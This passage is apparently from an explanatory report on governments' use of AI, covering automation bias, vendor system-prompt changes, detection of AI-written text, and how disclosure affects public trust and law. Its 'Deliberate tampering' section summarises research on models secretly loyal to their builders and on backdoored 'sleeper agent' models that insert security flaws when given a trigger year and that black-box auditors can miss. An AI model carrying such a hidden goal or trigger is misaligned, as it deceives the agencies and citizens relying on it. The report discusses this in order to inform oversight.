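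These results suggest that officials are more likely to agree selectively with a model than to obey it blindly. If Marta's caseworker already suspects people with irregular hours, they will see an 80% risk score as confirmation, whereas a caseworker who thinks such claims are usually honest may examine the score more closely. Human review can therefore correct a bad model in some offices and reinforce it in others.

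Most of the experiments also gave people a prediction or recommendation that they could compare with their own view. A caseworker who has read only an AI summary of Marta's file has no independent view to compare it with. The child protection trial therefore provides good evidence about scores but little about summaries.

### The same slant in many offices

When many people work separately, their mistakes partly cancel out, but the mistakes of a shared model may not. Suppose officials in 100 cities each set a water fee, and each is typically $20 too high or too low, at random. The average error will be about $2. If they all instead accept figures from the same model, which tends to be $10 too high, the average error will be about $10.

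Two conditions for this problem already exist: many offices use the same product, such as Microsoft Copilot in US agencies, and ordinary models can be biased even when no experimenter has made them so. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a replacement for the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. Gemini did the job broadly well, but its recommendations had substantial biases. The researchers could not tell whether these came from the training data or from choices by Google.

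*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how prominently models recommend AI when people ask for advice, and whether they overstate what AI jobs pay compared with similar jobs in computing. If a ministry asked a model with this bias how much to spend on AI, the advice could be skewed toward spending more.

The final step, that sharing a model leads to similar policies, is still argued rather than shown. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a politician who delegates analysis to a model as a client who knows less than the adviser and can't see the biases from its training. That is a reasonable description of the risk, but the researchers tested it by comparing models' explanations of Romanian bills with the official ones, and didn't measure a change in any law.

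Local governments copied each other long before AI. Kingsland's data centre rules began as another county's proposal, and a human lawyer might have copied the same clauses. But a council that copies from a county can name its source and read the original. When dozens of councils take a clause from a chatbot, each may believe that its wording is unique.

### Vendors and procurement rules

A company can change a model's behaviour for all its customers at once, usually through training or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that people outside the major AI companies know little about how those companies choose such settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a company makes its assistants more soothing in political conversations,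 which could soften some groups' complaints more than others'. In a summary of public comments, the same setting could turn an angry objection into a mild concern.

In May 2025, a change of this kind led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice if Grok had given one side's arguments a little more space. Two months later, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that the altered prompt affected any government work.

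Governments can influence the political slant of the AI they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. Supporters can argue that a government is entitled to insist on neutral tools, but critics can reply that an administration that defines neutrality also influences the advice its officials receive. The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt, but does not require them to make it public.

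### Deliberate tampering

The most serious version of this risk is a model that someone has secretly trained to serve their own interests. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call this a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a few people inside an AI company or a government could build models that appear to work for an institution but covertly work for their builders. If those models helped develop the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Their report is mainly about people using AI to seize power, for example through military systems. In a milder case, a model would draft sound policies except when a particular company's interests were involved.

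This is a forecast rather than a known case, but experiments have shown that some of the technical steps are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A government that tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would not have detected it.

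Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue one and gave the model to four teams. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. Most public bodies that rent a commercial model have roughly the same access as the fourth team. The other three teams also knew they were looking for something, and the model's designers were not a hostile government or a company with a motive to hide the goal.

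### How undisclosed use comes to light

More than 40% of public-sector employees in the United States used AI tools at work in 2025, according to survey figures that Transformer cites. Voluntary disclosure of AI-written laws is rare, and it can come too late to matter. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters and presented it unchanged. He told his colleagues only after it had passed, according to Jeantet and Savarese's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (2023). In September 2026 the use of AI caused a dispute before a vote in Fulton County, Georgia, where a commissioner said that some agenda items were wholly or partly AI-drafted, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

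Chat logs give the most detail. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, under freedom-of-information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department first refused a request for his whole history because it mixed personal and official use, then granted a request limited to official use. The City of San Jose, California, tries to avoid this problem through its *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*, which tells staff to record their AI use on a form and keep a separate account for city work.

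Whether a request for logs succeeds depends heavily on the goodwill of the person who holds them. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests and received one full export. The cities in Washington state released many logs but blacked out some details, such as those of an active police investigation. Logs also miss some influence. A chatbot keeps a transcript, but an assistant that suggests the next phrase inside a word processor may leave no record of the suggestions an official read and rejected.

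In October 2025 the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four US agencies, alleging that they had failed to answer requests for records on AI in rule-making. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus*, a law firm's summary, reports that the complaint covers SweetREX, the deregulation tool developed at the housing department. The complaint also alleges that the Office of Personnel Management used AI to summarise comments on its rule about career officials. The office's own digest of the comments left open whether it had done so.

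The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records on WISeR, a programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the US health insurance scheme mainly for older people. WISeR's existence was already public, but much of how it worked was not. According to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026), the first records showed delays, denials of care and reports of harm to patients. In October the group published more than 800 further pages. It campaigns for tighter limits on automated decisions, so its summary is not neutral, but anyone can read the records, which became available only after patients had begun to feel the effects.

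Other cases come to light mostly because someone used AI carelessly, as with the court rulings on AI-drafted reasons. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts how US congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna exposed her use of the chatbot Claude on a defence bill by accidentally pasting its advice into the public record. Two lawyers for the city of New Orleans resigned after a judge found nine invented cases in a court filing (ABA Journal, *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*). Suspicious citations also drew attention to the teenage pregnancy policy in *Hennepin County*.

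### Detecting AI-written text

Researchers can estimate how much AI-written text a large collection contains without identifying any single document. Language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of sentences by people and 5% of sentences by a model. If a share *a* of the sentences in a collection came from the model, the word should occur in this proportion of all sentences:

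(1 − *a*) × 1% + *a* × 5%

If the word actually occurs in 1.56% of them, *a* is 14%. Real estimates combine many words, so a change in how people use any one word affects the result less.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) applied this method to nearly 16,000 United Nations press releases, among other texts, and estimated that by late 2024 a model had written or substantially changed nearly 14% of their text. The figure is now two years old, and it measures wording rather than influence, since a press officer may have come up with every idea and asked a model only to fix the English. The method can also miss AI text that people have heavily edited, and it can mistake human text for AI text if people start to copy words that models often use.

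Judging a single document is harder. In a 2023 test, Liang and other colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-written. Detectors have improved since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), at the University of Chicago, found that the best one they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages, though short texts were more difficult. These results can become outdated when companies release new models or people use tools that disguise AI text.

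Even a good detector can produce many false positives if AI text is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 policy papers, of which 50 are AI-written. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 45 papers correctly and about ten incorrectly, so nearly one flag in five will be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for the prompts and drafts, but not proof that an official hid anything. A detector also can't find AI influence in a paper that officials wrote themselves after reading an AI summary.

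### What disclosure can do about each risk

A label disclosing that AI helped write a document does not show which ideas came from the model or who set the model's instructions. Warnings failed in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, but they were given to writers rather than readers, so the result doesn't show that such labels are useless. How labels affect readers' trust is a separate question. More detailed disclosure could help with each risk, but it would always leave gaps.

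| Risk | Disclosure that would help | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with an opinionated model | Saved prompts, suggestions and drafts, and the official's notes from before using AI | Ideas that the writer took from suggestions without accepting their text |
| Automation bias | Figures on how often staff depart from the AI's advice, and how often each was right | Errors in summaries, where there is no advice to depart from |
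| The same slant in many offices | The product and version each office used, so that researchers can test it | Staff use of general chatbots that no register lists |
| Slant from a vendor or procurement rule | The system prompt, the terms of the contract and a dated list of changes | Effects of training that the vendor doesn't understand or report |
| Deliberate tampering | Access for independent auditors to the model's weights and training data | A hidden loyalty that the auditors don't trigger or recognise |

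Ordinary disclosure helps least against tampering with the model, because the people responsible would lie and the officials using the model would not know about it. An agency could accurately name its model, publish every prompt and still pass on advice that serves somebody else's interests. It would also need protections such as comparing the advice with that of another company's model.

Disclosure would have been easy in Kingsland. If the city had stated on the agenda that ChatGPT had adapted another county's rules, a councillor might have asked who had checked them against the city's zoning code. Someone would still have had to check them, and the city would still have had to decide whether the law required a hearing.

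## Does disclosure raise or lower public trust?

In experiments, learning that AI was involved in a decision usually lowers people's trust or leaves it unchanged, although an explanation of a particular decision can raise it. Governments nevertheless often present disclosure as a way to earn trust. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* describes public awareness of algorithms as essential to building confidence in government. NL Digital Government (2026), a Dutch government website, calls the national Algorithm Register one of the most crucial tools for regaining trust after the childcare benefits scandal.

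People can want an agency to disclose its use of AI and still trust it less once it does, so surveys about whether people want disclosure can't show how disclosure affects trust. Disclosure can also raise people's trust without helping them judge whether the AI system works, so a rise in trust doesn't prove that disclosure has helped anyone.

### Do people want to know?

The UK government commissioned research on this question before it published its transparency standard. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes a month of online tasks and group discussions that 32 people completed. At the start, hardly any of them knew that public bodies used algorithms, though a few remembered the one that had set school-leaving grades in 2020.

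After discussing some examples, the participants felt strongly that anyone affected by an algorithm should know about it, and that all the information should be available somewhere. But most expected to look at it only if something went wrong. They cared most about what the algorithm did, why the public body used it and whom they could ask about it. They disagreed about whether they wanted to be told the risks. One participant, already anxious about algorithms, preferred not to know them because "it's going to happen anyway".

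When the researchers asked what mattered most, 38% chose simple information for people about decisions that affect them directly, and 31% chose detailed technical information about the same decisions. Only 9%, or three people, chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Later, when designing a notice themselves, some participants realised they would never read the details and decided that experts' access mattered more. Giving experts access to information only works if they find it useful, and the Dutch watchdogs in Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025) did not find it useful.

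Larger surveys also find support for openness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2024 survey in Portugal in which openness and firm rules mattered most for people's trust in public bodies' use of AI. But people do not always predict their own reactions correctly, and someone who sincerely says that openness would earn their trust may still dislike what they learn.

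### The UK's evaluation of its records

BritainThinks expected published records to increase trust only slightly, because few people would know to look for them. It thought signs, letters and local announcements would have more effect, especially where people had more at stake.

The UK's Government Digital Service says it analysed published records in March 2026 to find out how well they increased public understanding and trust. It says the work "provided insights" for future reporting but doesn't describe them in its announcement. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete. To measure trust, researchers would also have to question people who had read a record, and preferably compare them with similar people who had not.

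A month later, *Designing transparency for government AI* still listed public trust among the standard's purposes but reported no results. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data welcomes the standard but says in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that it is "not sufficient in earning trust". He wants governments to explain which problems their tools solve and to ask different communities what limits they would set.

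### The trust penalty

The trust penalty is the fall in trust when people learn that AI was used. The largest set of experiments on it, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), concerns ordinary work rather than government. In thirteen experiments, participants judged people such as professors, supervisors and analysts, or organisations such as investment funds. Those who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not.

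The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI in grading, 18% for a firm that used it in advertisements and 20% for a designer. The research had more than 5,000 participants in total.

Rewording the disclosure did not remove the loss of trust, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it was still present. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than after disclosure.

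In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tested a three-step explanation. People see using AI as a departure from the normal way of doing the job. They then think the person is less committed to the work, and that the result reflects that person's own judgement less. If this is right, the trust penalty may shrink as AI becomes a normal part of office work. The doubts about effort and judgement could last longer, because they don't depend on AI being unusual. Schilke and Reimann say in their 2025 summary for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

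People trusted a person who disclosed using AI less than they trusted an AI that did the task alone, according to Glessmer (2025), who discusses the research from a university teacher's point of view. If the same is true of government, telling Marta that a caseworker made the final decision with AI's help may not reassure her. But government may be different, because Marta can't choose another benefits agency the way a client can choose another designer, and she already knows that the agency works through forms and rules.

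### A test with government health posts

One experiment tested a real public agency's messages. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. Depending on the group, participants saw:

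- the posts with no mention of AI
- a statement that the CDC had not used AI
- a label saying that AI had edited the posts
- a label saying that AI had generated them
- no label at first, then a message that news reports had found the CDC using AI for such posts and choosing not to disclose it

As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made all four posts without AI. Everyone therefore saw work of the same quality, and any difference came from what they believed about it.

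On a seven-point scale, the labels lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18. They lowered trust in the CDC by only 0.01, too little to distinguish from chance. But trust in the CDC was 0.51 lower among people who found out about the hidden use afterwards than among those who never heard that it used AI. Long and colleagues also report that disclosure reduced trust in the agency by 0.18, but this figure combines the labels with the late exposure, so it makes the labels look more harmful than they were.

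They also report that people who saw a label learned less from the posts. The label reduced the odds of a correct answer by 17%, but participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, so it lowered scores by only two or three percentage points. Describing this as learning 17% less, as they do, overstates the loss, though a loss of that size could still matter in a health campaign that reaches millions of people.

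Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, found a similar pattern among 997 readers of news articles. A byline crediting AI, alone or with a human, had no significant effect on credibility. When readers later learned that the publisher had concealed its use of AI, they rated both the article and its source as less credible. These results are preliminary, but they are consistent with the finding in the CDC experiment and in Schilke and Reimann's work that trust falls more when concealed AI use is discovered than when AI use is disclosed.

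### Policy texts, official letters and government decisions

Labeling a policy text as AI-written may not change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels.

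A ministry could welcome this result, since admitting that AI wrote its case for a policy might not weaken the case. The result is less encouraging for people who hope labels will make readers more critical. The messages didn't come from a government, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would have made readers trust a ministry less.

Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, found that people rated messages between citizens and civil servants higher on clarity, politeness and trust after AI had revised them. The higher ratings came from the revised text rather than from a label disclosing AI use. An agency might gain trust by using AI to write more clearly, but lose some of it by disclosing that it used AI.

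Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied government decisions more directly. They asked 1,198 people in the UK to read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work, and others described AI handling routine parts of it, with benefits for the public. Trust in government was higher after the AI version (3.71 compared with 3.21), but people who read that version also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions.

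A third set of texts described the same benefits but added one problem, either that the government would come to depend on AI, that its decisions would be hard to understand, or that people would struggle to challenge them. Whichever problem people read about, their trust fell below the level for human officials. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and at least 65% of people wanted the government to use less AI.

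The AI texts also promised a better service, so the study did not test disclosure alone. It does show that an agency could make disclosure appear to raise or lower trust by choosing what to mention. A notice that advertises faster decisions but leaves out how hard they are to appeal would probably score well in a survey.

### Access and explanations

An agency can disclose an algorithm by letting people inspect it or by explaining what it did in a particular case. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two in scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the result did more for trust than giving access to the algorithm, though the effects varied between the two scenarios.

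A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues confirmed that explanations increase trust but found that access matters too. FORRT's replication database therefore lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. For someone like Marta, a sentence about why the model flagged her irregular hours would probably increase trust more than a link to its code.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments with representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Participants used a mock-up of a Dutch police system that gives recommendations to citizens. In the first experiment, people trusted the system more and were more likely to follow its recommendation when it came with any explanation, whether of the procedure, the reasons or both.

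Openness in general seems to have less effect. *Transparency and trust* describes three earlier experiments on government transparency and calls transparency a "hygiene factor", something people expect and mainly notice when it is missing. Transparency did not raise trust, and it could lower trust if people were disappointed by how open the government was. A register full of blank fields could disappoint people in the same way.

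### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what people think they could lose. The BritainThinks participants gave an average trust score of 7.5 out of 10 to a system that checks parking payments, 4.7 to one that decides where to send police officers and 3.9 to one that picks job candidates for interview. These averages come from a very small group, but the gap is large. The CDC experiment used health posts about hearing loss, which are closer to the parking case. The small penalty it found may therefore be a poor guide to decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a housing benefit, which is closer to the job application.

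People also differ in how much work they think the AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, in which a label made headlines seem less accurate because readers assumed that AI had done everything. According to Long and colleagues, the effect disappeared when a definition made clear that AI had only helped. But on the CDC posts, the single word "edited" did no better than "generated", so people may need a fuller explanation of the AI's role.

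Naming an official who is responsible for the result might help, but none of these experiments tested that. The nearest real example is a notice on the CDC's website, which says that the agency sometimes uses generative AI to help create public content and that its experts always review the content. The notice covers the whole agency, so a reader can't tell whether AI helped with a particular post or who checked it.

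Both of Grimmelikhuijsen's scenarios involved bad news, when people have most reason to want an explanation. An explanation could have a much smaller effect on people who get a favourable decision, since someone whose visa was approved, for example, might not care how the agency decided.

Many people also form their view of the government long before they read a notice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues. General information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for a policy. Existing trust in government, trust in AI and worries about privacy predicted both better. A 2024 study in Thailand similarly found that trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. Notices may therefore be least effective at raising trust where trust in government is already low.

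### Survey participants and real claimants

Most of this evidence comes from people who read a short text online and answered questions a few minutes later. They didn't need the benefit in the story to pay their rent. Marta would read her letter while worrying about her home, and she might distrust the agency because it refused her, whether or not the letter mentioned AI. She would also know facts that survey participants couldn't know about an invented case, such as how many hours she had worked in March. If the explanation got those facts wrong, she would have a good reason to distrust the system.

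Participants also pay closer attention than many claimants would. Wuttke and colleagues kept people from moving to the next page for 30 seconds, and about 99% could later identify the policy area they had read about. An agency can't make people spend time on a letter, so some claimants would miss a sentence about AI on the second page, and others would stop reading at the word "refused". The effect of a real notice on average trust could therefore be smaller than in a survey, even if the effect was larger among people who noticed the disclosure.

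Surveys also measure attitudes more often than actions. A claimant who distrusts an agency may appeal, give up or stay away next time, and these have different consequences. Online panels probably include few people who struggle with the internet or the national language, and many such people depend on public services. To find out how claimants react, an agency could add a disclosure notice to a random half of its letters and compare corrections, appeals and complaints over the following year.

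### When concealment pays

The trust penalty can give an agency a reason to hide its use of AI. Schilke and Reimann warn that it may encourage concealment and punish those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good. Suppose an agency cares only about how much people trust it. Disclosing AI costs it an amount of trust *d*. If it conceals the AI and somebody exposes it, it loses a larger amount *e*. If the probability of exposure is *p*, the agency does better on average by concealing whenever:

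*p* × *e* < *d*

In the CDC experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust in the agency by 0.01 points, and exposure of concealed use lowered it by 0.51 points. As an illustration, these figures imply that concealment would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure was below about 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.51).

That threshold is very uncertain, because a drop in trust as small as 0.01 is hard to measure precisely. The experiment's margin of error allows a true drop of up to about 0.17, which would raise the threshold to 33%. The agency may also care whether people believe its posts. If it values a point of message credibility as much as a point of trust in itself, the combined loss from disclosure is 0.19, and the threshold is 37%.

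Agencies are seldom exposed, because it usually takes a careless mistake, a lawsuit or an unusually successful records request. But one exposure can reveal a practice that affects many documents. Suppose an agency hides AI in 100 letters, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agency that considers each letter separately will see a 1% risk every time and may conceal the AI's involvement in all of them. If it made one decision for the whole year, it would probably disclose. The people who decide may also escape the consequences. A minister who expects to leave office next year can benefit from the extra trust now and leave the scandal to a successor. Part of the damage may fall on other public bodies, since *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites evidence that trust transfers between AI systems, local government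 and political leaders.

A compulsory disclosure rule can give agencies more reason to disclose if checks make hidden AI use more likely to be exposed. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could make people comply if organisations enforced the policy strictly, for example with AI detectors. Detectors make mistakes, so an audit of prompts and drafts would provide better evidence. Without checks, a rule makes exposure no more likely and puts agencies that obey it at a disadvantage to those that don't.

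The calculation leaves out things other than trust that most officials also care about, such as the law, their professional duties and the people they serve. It shows only that a government can't assume its agencies will disclose their use of AI out of self-interest.

### Does trust follow reliability?

The available experiments suggest that a simple label doesn't lead people to trust reliable government systems more and unreliable ones less, as disclosure ideally would. In Altay and Gilardi's study, labels made people doubt both true and false headlines, and the effect was the same whether a human or an AI had written the headlines.

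Explanations may raise trust even when a system doesn't deserve it. In the Dutch police experiments, every kind of explanation increased trust. The experiments didn't compare good recommendations with bad ones, so they don't show that people would follow an unreliable system just because it came with an explanation. But an agency could easily produce a fluent explanation for an unreliable system, and people who had only the explanation would struggle to tell that the system was unreliable.

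One BritainThinks participant, a man over 65 whom the report calls Peter, said repeatedly that he would need proof that a police algorithm worked. His trust rose from 4 to 7 out of 10 as he learned more about the subject, although he still wanted to hear later whether the algorithm had succeeded. His experience suggests that learning more can reassure people before they have the evidence they asked for.

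A better experiment would show people two benefit systems, one wrong in 2% of cases and the other in 20%. Some participants would learn only that both systems use AI, and others would also learn the error rates. A useful disclosure would widen the gap in trust between the two systems, even if it lowered average trust. Measuring only the average could make such a disclosure look like a failure.

### Is the trust penalty a reason not to disclose?

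The argument against disclosure is that trust benefits the public. People who trust a health agency are more likely to follow its advice, and people who trust a benefits agency may be more willing to claim what they are owed. If an AI-written post is as good as a human one, labeling it could harm people by making them doubt it. In the CDC experiment, for example, people gave less credit to sound advice when it was labeled, and learned slightly less from it.

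Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the use of AI would work best in the short term for an agency with no fear of detection, but they call it ethically questionable. They suggest that health agencies avoid AI in their messages unless its benefits make up for the loss of credibility.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the aim should be warranted trust, meaning trust that people have good reason to give. Unwarranted trust can harm people. Those who believed the Robodebt letters had little reason to challenge debts they did not owe. An asylum claimant who assumes a caseworker read the whole interview won't ask to check the summary. If the claimant learns about the summary, trusts the Home Office a little less as a result, and finds a missing fact, the loss of trust has helped.

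Some of the penalty may be a sensible response to new information. If Nadia learned that a model had supplied the reasons in her refusal letter after the officer had decided, she would be right to trust the letter less. Some people in the study by Wuttke and colleagues lost trust after reading that AI decisions would be hard to challenge, and they too were reacting to a real defect. An agency could restore that trust by making appeals easier, whereas leaving the problem out of the notice would only hide it.

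The reply doesn't justify every label, however, because a loss of trust that falls equally on good and bad systems isn't warranted either. Altay and Gilardi's results are evidence against a bare "AI-generated" label, but they don't show that people are better off not knowing. A loss of trust is much easier to justify for Marta's refusal than for a post about hearing loss, because she needs to know about the model to challenge its score, while a reader can check advice about loud music without knowing who wrote it.

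## How much AI use should trigger disclosure, and what should it say?

Marta has a stronger claim to know about the model that scored her than about a spelling checker that corrected her letter. A disclosure rule therefore needs a threshold for how much AI involvement triggers the duty to disclose. Current law and policy use four main thresholds. Public Citizen's proposal to label every document that AI produced in whole or in part comes close to a fifth, which would require disclosure of any AI use.

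### Five thresholds and five cases

The table applies each threshold to the same five cases:

- An official runs a spelling checker over a letter.
- A language model summarises Marta's sixty pages for her caseworker.
- A model ranks 300 applicants for a government job, and a manager reads the top 20 applications.
- An officer decides to refuse Nadia's café tables, and a model then writes the letter and its reasons.
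- A model writes the first draft of the regulation on irregular earnings.

| Threshold | Spell-checking a letter | Summarising a file | Ranking applicants | Drafting a refusal | Drafting a regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated (EU and UK data protection law) | No | No, if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful | Arguably, for the 280 whose applications nobody read | No | No |
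| Significant influence on a decision (UK register) | No | Probably, if it is a dedicated tool | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| Principal basis for a decision (US: M-25-21) | No | Only if the caseworker relied mainly on the summary | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |
| Substantially and directly related to a decision (Australia) | No | Probably | Yes | Unclear | No, unless the model uses personal information |
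| Any use at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "solely automated" test covers the fewest decisions. In the job case, the manager chose among 20 people, but the model alone rejected the other 280. Those applicants could argue that they faced a solely automated decision, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example.

The UK's test covers even tools that only assist an official, but not models that support broad policy, so its clearest gap is in regulations.

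OMB, the White House budget office that issued M-25-21, says a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the label just by having an official sign off on the decision. But it can argue that a ranking was one factor among several and so not a "principal" basis. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* applies the same test to recruitment. M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

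In Australia, the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) treats a program as "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in helping a person decide, and as "directly" related if it has a direct connection with the decision. A spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline would qualify if staff relied on the score to decide whom to help first, but a formula that only calculated a caller's age from a date of birth would not.

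It is hard to decide whether disclosure should be required when an AI assistant only summarises and advises. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) described a fictional aged-care agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible, then make the final decision themselves. In May 2026 it asked the public whether the duty to disclose should cover this use. The Law Council of Australia replied in *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* that the law's wording leaves "considerable latitude". The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted to limit the duty to programs that act autonomously, to draw attention to decisions that lack human oversight. That limit would bring the Australian test close to the European one.

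The broader reading is more convincing because the law would hardly need to mention programs that do something related to a decision if only autonomous programs counted. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision. The regulator's announcement of its guidance, OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), likewise refers to programs that "make or inform" decisions.

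All four existing tests could fail to cover Nadia's letter. They depend on whether AI influenced the decision, and the officer had already decided before the model wrote the reasons. Yet Nadia has to appeal against those reasons.

A rule covering any use of AI would apply even to spelling checks. If a caseworker used AI features 20 times a day and took a minute to record each use, the records would take up more than 4% of a 7.5-hour day, mostly for uses that nobody will question. Even the US federal inventory, the closest existing rule to this, leaves out AI embedded in common products such as word processors.

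Basing the duty on tasks might work better. Officials would disclose AI use whenever a tool selected or summarised evidence about a person, scored or ranked them, or supplied reasons for a decision. For general rules, they would disclose it when a tool produced evidence, sorted comments or drafted the text. Officials usually know which of these tasks a tool did, but people are much worse at judging how far a tool influenced them, as the experiments with opinionated writing assistants showed. However, some people would receive notices about AI that made no difference to their case.

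The duties that follow from crossing a disclosure threshold matter as much as the threshold itself. Australia's federal duty requires only an entry in a privacy policy. Since July 2026, a Western Australian law has required the bodies it covers to notify people when automating significant decisions about them. Those people can also ask for an explanation and for a human to intervene.

### Article 50(4): labels on public texts

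The EU AI Act has a separate test for published text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act also exempts legally authorised uses for detecting or prosecuting crime.

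The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a text as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it. They count politics, health and public services among matters of public interest. The rule would therefore cover a ministry's web page about a benefit cut, but not Marta's refusal letter, which is private correspondence, or a policy paper that stays inside the ministry. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

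It is unclear whether a regulation counts as public-interest text. Its main purpose is to bind people rather than inform them, and none of the Commission's examples is a law. A press release or web page explaining the regulation would fit the rule more easily.

In one of the Commission's examples, a weather institute must label an AI-generated storm warning that it posts without anyone reviewing it. In another, an agency doesn't need to label an AI-generated safety warning because an official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it.

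The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the content deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough. If staff use AI to make a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. The public must also be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

Public bodies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code written by independent experts. By its own description, it adds no duties beyond the Act. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. Signatories put an "AI" icon or an equivalent label where readers will see it, such as near the headline. To use the exemption, a public body that signs must have a review policy that names who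 is responsible and describes the staff and procedures involved, but it does not have to document each review. An inspector who questions an unlabelled press release may therefore find a sound policy but no evidence that anyone checked that text.

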